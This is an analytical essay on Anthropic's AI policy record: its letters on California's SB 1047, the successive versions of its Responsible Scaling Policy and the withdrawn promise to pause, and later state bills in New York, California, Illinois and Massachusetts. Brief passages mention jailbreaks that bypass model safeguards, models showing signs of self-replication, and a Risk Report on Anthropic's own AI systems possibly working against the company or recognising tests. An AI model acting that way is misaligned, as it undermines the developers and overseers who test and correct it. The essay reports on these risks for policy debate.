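In a letter from Dario Amodei to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) called the bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original" and said that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added "we are not certain of this". The benefits it listed were that companies would have to adopt safety plans and be honest about them, that liability would reward plans that worked, and that both would push companies to invest in the science of reducing risk. Its concerns were that the arrangements for audits were ambiguous, that the attorney general could still seek injunctions before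 any harm occurred, and that the legislature had kept the identity checks, the short reporting deadline and the broad whistleblower protections.

Even so, Anthropic thought these burdens would probably be manageable if the state used its powers sensibly. Anthropic did not ask Newsom to sign the bill, so calling its letter an endorsement overstates it. But some safety advocates claim that Anthropic tried to kill the bill, which is much harder to reconcile with the letter, where Anthropic told the governor that the bill would probably do more good than harm.

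### Enforcement before harm

The critics' best objection to Anthropic's July proposal is that a law meant to prevent catastrophes should be enforceable before one happens. A lawsuit cannot undo a pandemic, and a company can pay victims only what it has. The threat of liability also does little to deter managers who think the danger is imaginary. Anthropic presented this as an advantage. It wrote that sceptics could choose not to guard against risks they didn't believe in, "though they do so at their own peril", but most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

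Anthropic replied that a company that expects to share liability for a disaster has a reason to prevent it, and knows more about its models than a state agency does. It argued that regulators might specify the wrong safeguards, and that the industry might keep using them after it had learned better. Anthropic also told Newsom that one of the worst outcomes for the field would be for people to associate rules against catastrophic risk with "burdensome or illogical rules".

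Limited knowledge about AI safety was a good reason for the state not to write detailed safety tests in 2024, but a weaker reason to stop it from challenging a plainly inadequate protocol. The July bill already let companies write their own protocols and required them only to "consider" official guidance. Anthropic had reason to be suspicious, because the bill also authorized the new division to issue "more specific components of or requirements under" the developers' duties. A narrower amendment could have limited that power while still letting the attorney general sue a company whose testing was clearly inadequate.

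Anthropic's own timetable is also awkward for it, because the danger could arrive before the rules. In August it warned that serious misuse of AI could become possible in as little as one to three years, and suggested that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two to three. Anthropic did roughly keep to this schedule, however. By 2026 it was asking for compulsory testing and audits, and for a government power to block dangerous releases.

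This objection is much weaker against the bill the legislature passed. That version still required a protocol before training, prohibited the release of unreasonably dangerous models and allowed injunctions before anyone was hurt. It also allowed fines without a catastrophe, for lesser injuries, property damage or an imminent threat. A safety advocate could reasonably prefer the July text, which made fines easier to impose.

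### Did the amendments help?

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, he raised concerns about which models it covered. Most of Anthropic's amendments dealt with other matters, such as enforcement and oversight, and its proposal on coverage would have let the state raise the threshold but not lower it. If coverage was the decisive problem, most of the amendments Anthropic won did not address it.

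The bill already had strong support in the legislature before the amendments. The Senate passed the earlier, stricter version 32–1 in May, according to Tech Policy Press. After the amendments, the Assembly approved the bill 49–15 (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and the Senate gave its final approval 29–9 (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*), according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. So Senate support fell slightly even as the bill got weaker. The amendments may have prevented a bigger drop or helped the bill through the Appropriations Committee, but there is no sign in the votes that they saved it. Getting that far was unusual, since Congress had failed to pass anything similar, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) pointed out.

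Many opponents still opposed the bill after the amendments. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the amendments' "additional flexibility and clarity" but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". Three days later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and asked for a veto. A Reuters report on Anthropic's August letter, carried by ThePrint, said that Google and Meta had expressed concerns to Wiener and that OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead.

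Amodei gave his own account in December 2026, in a reply on X to a campaigner for AI regulation. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) includes a complete Chinese translation. Amodei says Anthropic soon concluded that a veto was almost certain unless at least one large AI company was willing to be neutral. He says Anthropic did not yet count as large, and the companies that did hated the bill far more than they usually hate legislation. He is fairly sure that the original version never had a chance of becoming law.

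He therefore looked for a compromise, and says he spent hours a day on it for several weeks while running a company of 500 people. He read the bill closely, asked other companies about their objections, and studied how laws had worked in other industries. He also read economic theory to see whether the accusation of regulatory capture made sense, and decided that for AI it mostly didn't. He drafted several alternative designs for the bill, discussed them with Wiener's team, and turned one into a formal proposal with Anthropic's lawyers. He wrote most of the July letter, though Anthropic's state policy lead signed it.

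Anthropic then tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition. Amodei believes it nearly succeeded, but the other companies decided the amended bill was still too strict. Anthropic thought any further concessions would leave a bill not worth supporting. After the August letter, Amodei called Newsom to repeat the company's position. He says one investor had made an extreme threat to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright, while safety advocates attacked the company for compromising.

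This account is plausible, and the letters support parts of it. If Anthropic had wanted to sink the bill while looking helpful, it would not have needed to propose such a detailed alternative or tell the governor that the bill was probably worthwhile. Amodei's forecast also looks partly right, because Newsom vetoed the softer bill and so was unlikely to have signed the harsher one. But the veto also shows that the compromise failed in its main political purpose. Safety advocates gave up fines before harm occurred and a dedicated regulator, and no large AI company that opposed the bill became neutral in return.

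Anthropic might have done more for the bill with a different approach. In July it had publicly said that the state might "simply be wrong" about how to prevent catastrophes, and in August it still expressed doubts alongside its support. A governor looking for reasons to refuse could find several in letters from the AI company best known for worrying about safety. An unreserved endorsement in August, after Wiener had accepted so many of its requests, would have removed that excuse. It might not have changed Newsom's mind, since the larger companies would still have opposed the bill. The best evidence on this would be his private discussions with them and with Amodei.

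Anthropic later became more critical of the bill. In August 2024 it wrote that the amendments had "greatly reduced" its worries about innovation. But when it endorsed SB 53, a later California bill based on disclosure, it referred to the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", although the amendments had removed or softened many of them. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, called Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

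Amodei also accuses safety advocates more broadly of unintentionally helping to create the coalition that fought AI regulation throughout 2025 and 2026. He thinks they did this by pushing an overly strong bill and making it a partisan cause on social media. They may have made unnecessary enemies, but the Chamber of Commerce and the big AI companies also opposed the compromise Amodei had helped design, so a milder bill at the start probably would not have kept the coalition from forming.

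## The Responsible Scaling Policy and the dropped promise to pause

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the main written limit on how Anthropic built frontier models was still one it had set for itself, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 19 September 2023. In it, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if it did not have the right safeguards ready. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, except in two narrow cases. The dispute about staying behind the frontier depends on people's memories of conversations, but Anthropic has published every version of the RSP, so readers can check most of what each side claims about the promise to pause.

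### How the 2023 policy worked

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), based loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Each level paired dangerous capabilities with the safeguards they required. A chess program was at ASL-1. Anthropic put Claude 2, its newest model, at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but did not yet seem to pose a real risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised to do so before training an ASL-3 model.

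Some safeguards, mainly security against theft, had to be ready before Anthropic trained or stored a model at a given level. Others, such as automatic detection of misuse, had to be ready before anyone, including Anthropic's own staff, used the model. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its ability to build models got ahead of its ability to meet these requirements. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to the British government's proposals, called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

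Suppose Anthropic had been training a model that might soon be able to help a terrorist make a biological weapon. Under the 2023 policy, it would have had to take these steps:

1. Test the model at least every three months, and whenever its "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computation that older methods would have needed to produce an equally capable model, so it counts better methods as well as more chips.
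2. If a test gave a warning, check whether ASL-3 security was ready. If it was, Anthropic could switch it on and continue training.
3. If it was not, pause training and investigate. If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic could write a better one, update the policy and carry on. If the model really was close to ASL-3, training had to wait for the security. If the model had already passed ASL-3, Anthropic had to lock down its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and consider deleting them.
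4. Before release, ask world-class experts to try to extract dangerous information, probably for dozens of hours on each topic. Anthropic could release the model only if they failed to get anything that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic wanted the tests to give early warnings and aimed for a sixfold safety margin. If a test would give a warning at 100 units of effective compute, the danger should begin at around 600. A model that narrowly avoided a warning at 99 units would have its next test at 396, still well below 600.

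The procedure relied heavily on Anthropic's honesty. The company ran the tests, decided which warnings were false alarms, and could amend the policy if its board approved after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But no step depended on what other companies did. In a footnote, Anthropic said it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". If other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

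Anthropic did foresee one situation, an "extreme emergency", in which it might substantially loosen the rules because of someone else's conduct. An example was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments, and would explain its reasons publicly as far as it could.

### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

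The second version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), took effect on 15 October 2024. It kept the commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing a catastrophe without adequate safeguards, but made many of the rules less exact. It extended the testing interval from three months to six, dropped the sixfold margin, and replaced tests chosen in advance with a requirement to argue that each model was far enough from the danger. Early signs of self-replication would now lead to more testing instead of automatically requiring ASL-3. The policy also added a threshold for models that could speed up AI research and a requirement for internal reports on capabilities and safeguards.

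Some of these changes followed Anthropic's own lapses. In a log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it completed one round of tests three days late and had not designed the tests in one area to establish the sixfold margin. In both cases it relaxed the rule. It had reasons, since frequent deadlines left less time to improve the tests and nobody knew how to measure the margin with confidence. The lapses were small, and the public knows about them because Anthropic disclosed them. Still, Anthropic concluded from its first year that its policies needed "more flexibility" and that it had to track its compliance better. An outside regulator might have concluded that Anthropic needed better tests.

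Anthropic retreated more clearly in version 2.1, of 31 March 2025. It wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" its commitment to define the tests for each level before developing models at the level below, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not come grouped in neat levels. The same version added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, but did not specify the safeguards such a model would need. When the first ASL-3 model arrived less than two months later, Anthropic had therefore only partly defined the next level, although it had promised in 2023 to define it in advance.

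The most suspicious change came on 14 May 2025, with version 2.2. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) widened the exclusion to all "sophisticated" insiders, with or without state backing. It defined these as people who had access to the systems that process model weights or could request temporary access, which makes them the people best placed to steal the weights.

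About a week later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model for which it activated ASL-3 protections. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a forum post published that day, safety evaluators had found that the model might help novices build biological weapons.

Anthropic called the change to the security standard minor. It argued that large numbers of people were more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak, a trick that bypasses a model's safeguards, than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. That ranking of the threats is reasonable, but a single thief could publish the weights online and give everyone a copy without safeguards. In 2023 Anthropic had written that a stolen ASL-3 model would pose "a significant risk of catastrophe".

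The documents show that Anthropic narrowed the standard just before having to meet it, but not that it would have failed the old one or made the change for that reason. An internal assessment of its security against the earlier wording would show whether it met the old standard.

By the May 2025 version, Anthropic had also made more room for competition as an excuse. The 2023 exception had required something like a rogue state and an imminent global catastrophe. Now, if a rival was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It reasoned that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. If it did lower them, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate.

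### What Anthropic removed in version 3

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every frontier company should do. The stricter safeguards are mostly in the recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

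Version 3.0 removed the general commitment to stop. Under version 2.2, if a model needed ASL-3 security that Anthropic did not yet have, the company had to pause training any new model that was at least as capable. If temporary protections could not make an existing model safe enough, Anthropic had to withdraw it from use or even delete its weights. Version 3.0 contains no equivalent rule.

Anthropic also lowered its obligations for models that dramatically speed up AI research. Version 2.2 required security strong enough to stop a state from stealing such a model. Version 3.0 recommends that level of security for the industry, while Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, monitor its AI development closely and test its models for dangerous goals. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its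 revised threshold for this kind of acceleration, based on what it expected from future models. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would probably have needed the stronger security.

Two commitments to delay remain in an appendix, and both apply only to "highly capable" models. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as careful as they are. Neither commitment applies in a close race with even one careless rival, although that is when a pause would set Anthropic back most and when outsiders would most want a promise.

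### The bioweapons example under the 2026 policy

If the model in the earlier example could help people with basic technical training make a known biological weapon, the 2026 policy would still give the public considerable protection. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards, which include classifiers (separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests and answers). Those safeguards now exist, so Anthropic probably wouldn't need to pause at this threshold under either policy.

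The two policies differ more for a stronger model. Suppose a model could help a well-funded team create a new disease as deadly as COVID-19, and Anthropic did not yet have good enough security to protect the model from determined attackers. The 2023 policy would have required Anthropic to pause training until it had defined the next safety level and had the necessary security in place. Under the 2026 policy, Anthropic would extend its ASL-3 safeguards to more uses, tell policymakers about the threat, and publish an analysis of the risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, would then decide whether the benefits justified going ahead. If their case depended heavily on the danger that rivals already posed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would also have to approve it.

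Anthropic could still decide to stop at any point. But its two remaining commitments to delay would not force it to stop over a model that was mediocre at improving AI, even if that model could help design a pandemic, because Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model by its effect on AI research.

### What Anthropic added

Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. It has to explain how large the remaining danger is in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as bad, and why it thinks the benefits justify that danger. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) devotes more than sixty pages to the possibility of its own AI systems working against the company. It calls the worst hidden form of this "very unlikely", but lists ways that judgment could be wrong,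 such as models recognizing tests more often than Anthropic believes. These requirements are a large improvement on the 2023 policy, which only required Anthropic to share test results where possible.

Outside review of Risk Reports is also new. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they receive a nearly complete copy of the report. They can publicly criticize its reasoning and what Anthropic left out of the public version, but they cannot block a model. Version 3.0 required a review only if the report covered a "highly capable" model and the public version omitted information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Since April 2026, Anthropic must also arrange a review whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks. The 2025 policy already had anonymous reporting by staff and a yearly outside check on whether Anthropic had followed its procedures.

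The third addition is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of public goals that Anthropic says are "not hard commitments". One goal was to build a system that could find jailbreaks for biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic achieved this in October 2026, almost three months early. The work sounds useful, but Anthropic both chose the goal and decided that it had been met.

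Anthropic revised version 3 four times in less than five months:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Stated more clearly that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it; clarified the threshold for automating AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons from significantly helping skilled teams to replacing scarce experts, but lowered the scale of disaster the weapons must be able to cause |
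| 3.4 | 8 July | Revised the AI research threshold again; required Anthropic to disclose each omission from a public Risk Report; let it show the complete report to as few as 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

The trust's new power is a real gain, because Anthropic's managers can no longer choose reviewers without its consent. The change for staff is a loss, although Anthropic had a plausible security reason for restricting its most sensitive information as it grew. In the latest text of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the two commitments do not cover. Version 3.4 was still in force when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December.

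### Anthropic's defence

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the change to TIME. Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes him as saying that with AI advancing so rapidly, the company did not feel "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Futurism quotes him as telling TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

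Anthropic gives a fuller version of this reasoning in the policy. It describes a collective action problem, which no single company can fix because the result depends on what everyone does. Anthropic argues that if it paused while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace, it would lose its ability to do research on the most capable models, and the world could end up less safe. This is also its general case against pausing alone.

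A second justification concerns honesty. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that a company that must stop when a model crosses a threshold has an incentive not to declare that it has. There is some evidence for this worry. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that its newest model had not crossed an important threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like. In November, with much less at stake under the policy, it declared that it had met a higher threshold. Its models had improved in the meantime, so the incentive may not explain the difference. But a warning is less useful if the company can carry on anyway.

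Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the new version in a personal capacity. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) expected people to be upset that Anthropic was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did to keep himself from steering towards the Sirens. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

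He is right that Anthropic could always revise the policy. The 2023 version describes how to amend it and says that Anthropic will probably need to. But his claim about the warning fits the 2025 text much better than the original. In 2023 Anthropic expected most changes to be "incremental", and the substantial loosening it could imagine was a response to an imminent global catastrophe. In a footnote, it specifically refused to use other companies' models as an excuse for its own. Anthropic itself also gave the impression of a binding promise by describing the main requirements as "difficult, binding constraints".

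### A promise that gave way to competition

Critics mainly complain that Anthropic made a promise that was supposed to hold under competition and then dropped it because of competition. The documents support this. OpenAI was already selling GPT-4 when Anthropic published the policy in September 2023, and Anthropic had told investors that year that it planned to compete with OpenAI, so it knew that pausing could mean falling behind. A company with no rivals loses relatively little by waiting a few months for better security, so a promise to pause matters most when a rival is catching up. Kaplan's explanation describes the circumstances in which people were relying on Anthropic to keep the promise.

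Anthropic can reply that competition became more intense than it had expected, and that governments did less. Both claims are plausible, and California's failure to enact SB 1047 is an example of the second. But Anthropic did not make its 2023 promise conditional on new laws or on its rivals' good behaviour, and fewer people would have considered it a promise if it had.

The timing is harder to judge. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful companies went ahead, had "not yet arisen", so it could have kept the old commitment until a pause was necessary. Changing the rule early was more honest than changing it just before a launch, and it gave employees and legislators time to respond. But Anthropic also gave up a deadline that had been pushing its staff to build better safeguards. It credits the earlier policy with this effect and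 hopes the Roadmap's goals will replace it, but a public goal that the company can miss without stopping work is unlikely to put as much pressure on staff.

Karnofsky also addresses the worry that Anthropic is signalling that it will be the first to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, where each company gains by racing whatever the others do, but all would be better off if they all held back. A company that always holds back may lose. A better strategy is often to hold back if the others do, as long as everyone can see who is cooperating. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors is a step in this direction. But the promise applies only if every competitor with a highly capable model has contained the risk, so one reckless company would release Anthropic from it. Anthropic can expect that condition to fail, because several American and Chinese companies are in the race.

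At least some people had reason to rely on the promise. In the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalled many conversations with Anthropic employees about whether the company had promised not to push the frontier. In almost every one, the employees contrasted any such vague promises with the RSP, which they called an explicit commitment that he should hold Anthropic to. This is one person's recollection, but it matches Anthropic's public statements. The company called the RSP a "public commitment" in the policy's first paragraph and singled out the pause when it addressed the British government. GovAI adds that safety frameworks like this one became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Those laws may outlast the promise that helped inspire them, which is a point in favour of Anthropic's race to the top, but they also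 show how far others had built on its example.

The policy documents don't support some critics' further claim that Anthropic broke its promise. Apart from the small lapses Anthropic disclosed, they show no sign that it trained or released a model that the version then in force prohibited. Anthropic used its power to amend the policy, published the new text and gave its reasons. People who had relied on the original promise lost much the same thing as if Anthropic had broken it, but announcing the retreat at least gave them a chance to object.

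Since then, Anthropic has also held back without a rule requiring it to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. This counts against the idea that it dropped the commitment because it would never accept the drawbacks of caution. But the pause applies to release, and Anthropic can end it whenever it likes. The 2023 policy also covered training, and it set out publicly what would have to happen before work could resume.

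### The objection about present harms

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's effects on society, argues that the policy always neglected the harm AI is already doing. On this view, the argument about the pause matters less, because even the strictest version of the policy left that harm out.

She is right about the policy's scope. In 2023 Anthropic's main commitments covered only catastrophes directly caused by an AI model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A chatbot that gave one person lethal advice, or a biased system that made thousands of people lose a job, would not have triggered a pause. In 2026 Anthropic described the risks it had in mind in even more extreme terms, as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

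Anthropic answers that it deals with other harms elsewhere. From the beginning, it described the RSP as complementary to its work on misinformation, bias and privacy, and the ASL-2 rules included a ban on uses that could cause direct and severe harm to individuals. So the RSP's text supports Khlaaf's criticism of the policy, but it cannot show that the company as a whole neglected these problems. It does show which dangers Anthropic thought serious enough to stop for, and none of the harms that concern Khlaaf ever had its own threshold.

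## State bills after SB 1047: New York, Illinois and others

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because nobody else had the power to enforce it. Since Newsom vetoed SB 1047, several state legislatures have tried to create that power, and safety advocates accuse Anthropic of obstructing them. They say it supports laws that require companies to disclose their safety practices but resists laws that require those practices to be adequate. This describes Anthropic fairly well in 2025, but by the summer of 2026 it was supporting mandatory audits in Illinois and campaigning in Massachusetts for a stricter bill that OpenAI and Google opposed.

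### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. LawAI, a legal research institute, says the bill would give two main duties to developers that spent at least $100 million on training. They would have to write and publish a safety protocol for their most powerful models, and have "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks of a disaster that killed more than 100 people or did more than $1 billion in damage. If a company failed in either duty, the state attorney general could sue it for between $10 million and $30 million.

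The second duty made RAISE more than a disclosure law, because a company with an excellent protocol but poor safeguards would still have violated it. The sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, argued for the bill much as Anthropic argues for regulation in general. In a July statement, *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*, Gounardes (2025) cited a warning from OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant".

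Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's co-founders, criticized the bill in a public thread soon after the vote. He said that some key definitions were too broad for companies to know how to comply, that 72 hours was too short a deadline for reporting safety incidents, and that a company might get no chance to correct a deficient safety plan before the state took action. He also warned that the state could impose multi-million-dollar fines for "minor, technical violations", which he called "a real risk to smaller companies". Clark did not say that Anthropic opposed the bill, but the thread was clearly not an endorsement.

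Bores called parts of the thread misleading or inflammatory. He pointed out that the bill applied only to companies spending more than $100 million on computing power for their final training runs, and that courts usually save maximum fines for severe violations. New York's financial firms already had to report cyberattacks within 72 hours, and RAISE required only a short initial report. He thought giving companies a chance to fix violations before any penalty would make enforcement "effectively toothless".

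Bores made the stronger argument about small companies. A start-up with rich investors and no revenue could in principle cross the $100 million line, but a company that can spend that much on training is small only compared with Anthropic and its main rivals. Clark was more persuasive on letting firms correct mistakes. A firm that misreads a new law in good faith should probably get a warning first, although a guaranteed warning would let a careless firm wait until the state caught it. The legislature could have let firms fix paperwork errors without penalty while still penalizing missing safeguards.

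New York ended up with a much milder law. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to publish safety frameworks, and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. The new threshold exempts start-ups and the fines are far smaller, but the law keeps the 72-hour deadline. It replaces the general duty to have appropriate safeguards with disclosure requirements.

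The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but that it disappeared during months of negotiations under heavy industry influence. The Springfield Business Journal reports that New York still requires a single audit when a company first becomes large enough. But two law firms' comparisons of the statutes, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), say New York has no such requirement, and the law firms are more likely to be right.

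There is no public evidence that Anthropic asked for the audits to be dropped, and Clark's list of complaints did not mention them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive says the company helped pass RAISE. If so, it presumably helped with the final law, not the bill Clark criticized. Letters and drafts from the negotiations would show which changes Anthropic wanted.

### SB 53 and preemption

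Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Wiener's follow-up to SB 1047 in California, on 8 September 2025. The law makes large developers publish safety frameworks and protects employees who report certain dangers. Companies must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat. Anthropic had tried and failed to get the 15-day deadline into SB 1047.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. The legislature removed that requirement "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Critics therefore describe SB 53 as a diluted law that suited Anthropic. In the December 2026 reply that 凤凰网 published in translation, Amodei says Anthropic wanted the strongest bill it could get and had written a stronger draft, which the bill's authors used as a source. He says they then had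 to compromise so that at least one other large AI company would stay neutral. This fits the committee's account, but neither shows what Anthropic asked for. If Anthropic published its draft, readers could check whether it included audits.

Amodei also defended the bill by arguing that its financial threshold would keep it from stifling start-ups, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Bores had made a similar argument to Clark about RAISE.

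Anthropic did more for state regulation by fighting federal preemption. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reported that Amodei wrote that a moratorium without a federal plan would be "the worst of both worlds". He says Anthropic put a lot of money and effort into resisting several preemption attempts, and funded opposition to Leading the Future, a political group that fights AI regulation. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* attributes the moratorium's defeat to governors, attorneys general and state lawmakers, so Anthropic was one opponent among many. Still, a company that wanted only mild rules could have kept quiet and let Congress block state laws.

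But in the same op-ed, Amodei wrote that state laws should be "narrowly focused on transparency". Clark said the same about RAISE, and added that ideally there would be one rule for the whole country. So in 2025 Anthropic defended the states' power to regulate but asked them to use it lightly. By December 2026 Amodei was saying that federal rules should mainly set a minimum, although draft federal text leaked from Anthropic that autumn had contained a preemption clause that he admits was too broad.

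### Illinois

Illinois went further than California or New York with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law and with their own safety frameworks. They must also give employees an anonymous way to report concerns, send those employees monthly updates, and report to directors every quarter. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

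Amodei says Anthropic played a key part in getting the law passed. Anthropic did support the bill, but so did OpenAI, according to the Daily Herald. The newspaper reports that the House passed it unanimously and that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. The main industry opposition came from groups such as TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, whose representative complained that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

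Amodei thinks a bill needs another big company to be at least neutral. OpenAI went further and supported this one, so its support may have mattered more than Anthropic's, which legislators could take for granted. Public accounts of the bill mention Anthropic's support but don't describe it as decisive. The sponsors could say who drafted the audit requirement and whose support changed votes.

Amodei's claim that SB 53 prepared the way for stronger laws is better supported. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as largely modelled on the California and New York laws, with the audits added. In WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*, safety experts said the bill would be the country's leading check on the power of major AI companies.

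The audits are seriously limited, though, because they test whether a company follows a framework that it writes itself. If the Illinois audits had been in force when Anthropic removed its general promise to pause, an auditor would have started checking the company against the weaker text.

### Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana

Amodei also says that SB 53 allowed Anthropic to advance stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He does not identify the bills or say what Anthropic did for each, which makes his claim hard to check for Florida, Utah and Louisiana.

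The Tennessee bill would have gone further than SB 53 by requiring AI companies to publish plans for protecting children as well as plans for catastrophic risks. But amendments may have left it weaker than SB 53 in another respect. They narrowed the definition of a catastrophic risk and let companies publish summaries of their safety practices instead of fuller disclosures, according to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026). Andrew Doris, an analyst at the Secure AI Project, a non-profit that supports such laws, told a state advisory council that the White House had reviewed the bill and that the text included its feedback.

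The bill passed the House in April 2026 (LegiScan, *TN HB1898*, 2026) but never became law (State of Tennessee, 2026), so "advanced" is accurate only in the sense that the bill made progress in the legislature. StateScoop's account of how the bill changed describes a White House role and doesn't mention Anthropic.

David Sacks, an opponent of Anthropic, made the boldest claim about its influence. In 2025, he accused the company of regulatory capture and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks had a reason to exaggerate, since state laws are easier to dismiss if one company is behind them all.

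### Massachusetts

The Massachusetts proposal is the best evidence that Anthropic now supports more than disclosure. In July 2026 the state Senate passed an economic development bill that would make leading AI companies undergo independent reviews of their models' catastrophic risks at least every 120 days. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) explains that, unlike in the Illinois audit, reviewers would assess the danger itself, whatever the company's own framework said about it, and their findings would be public. The state could not use those findings to halt development.

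The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), a floor amendment from that month, sets out such a system in detail. Evaluators would get the company's unredacted safety documents and access to its most capable models. They would examine how far the models could automate AI research, and say publicly whether they disagreed with the company's estimate of the risk. They would have to be financially independent of the company, but the company would choose them and could pay them market rates if the state found no other funding. An evaluator might therefore be lenient in order to be hired again.

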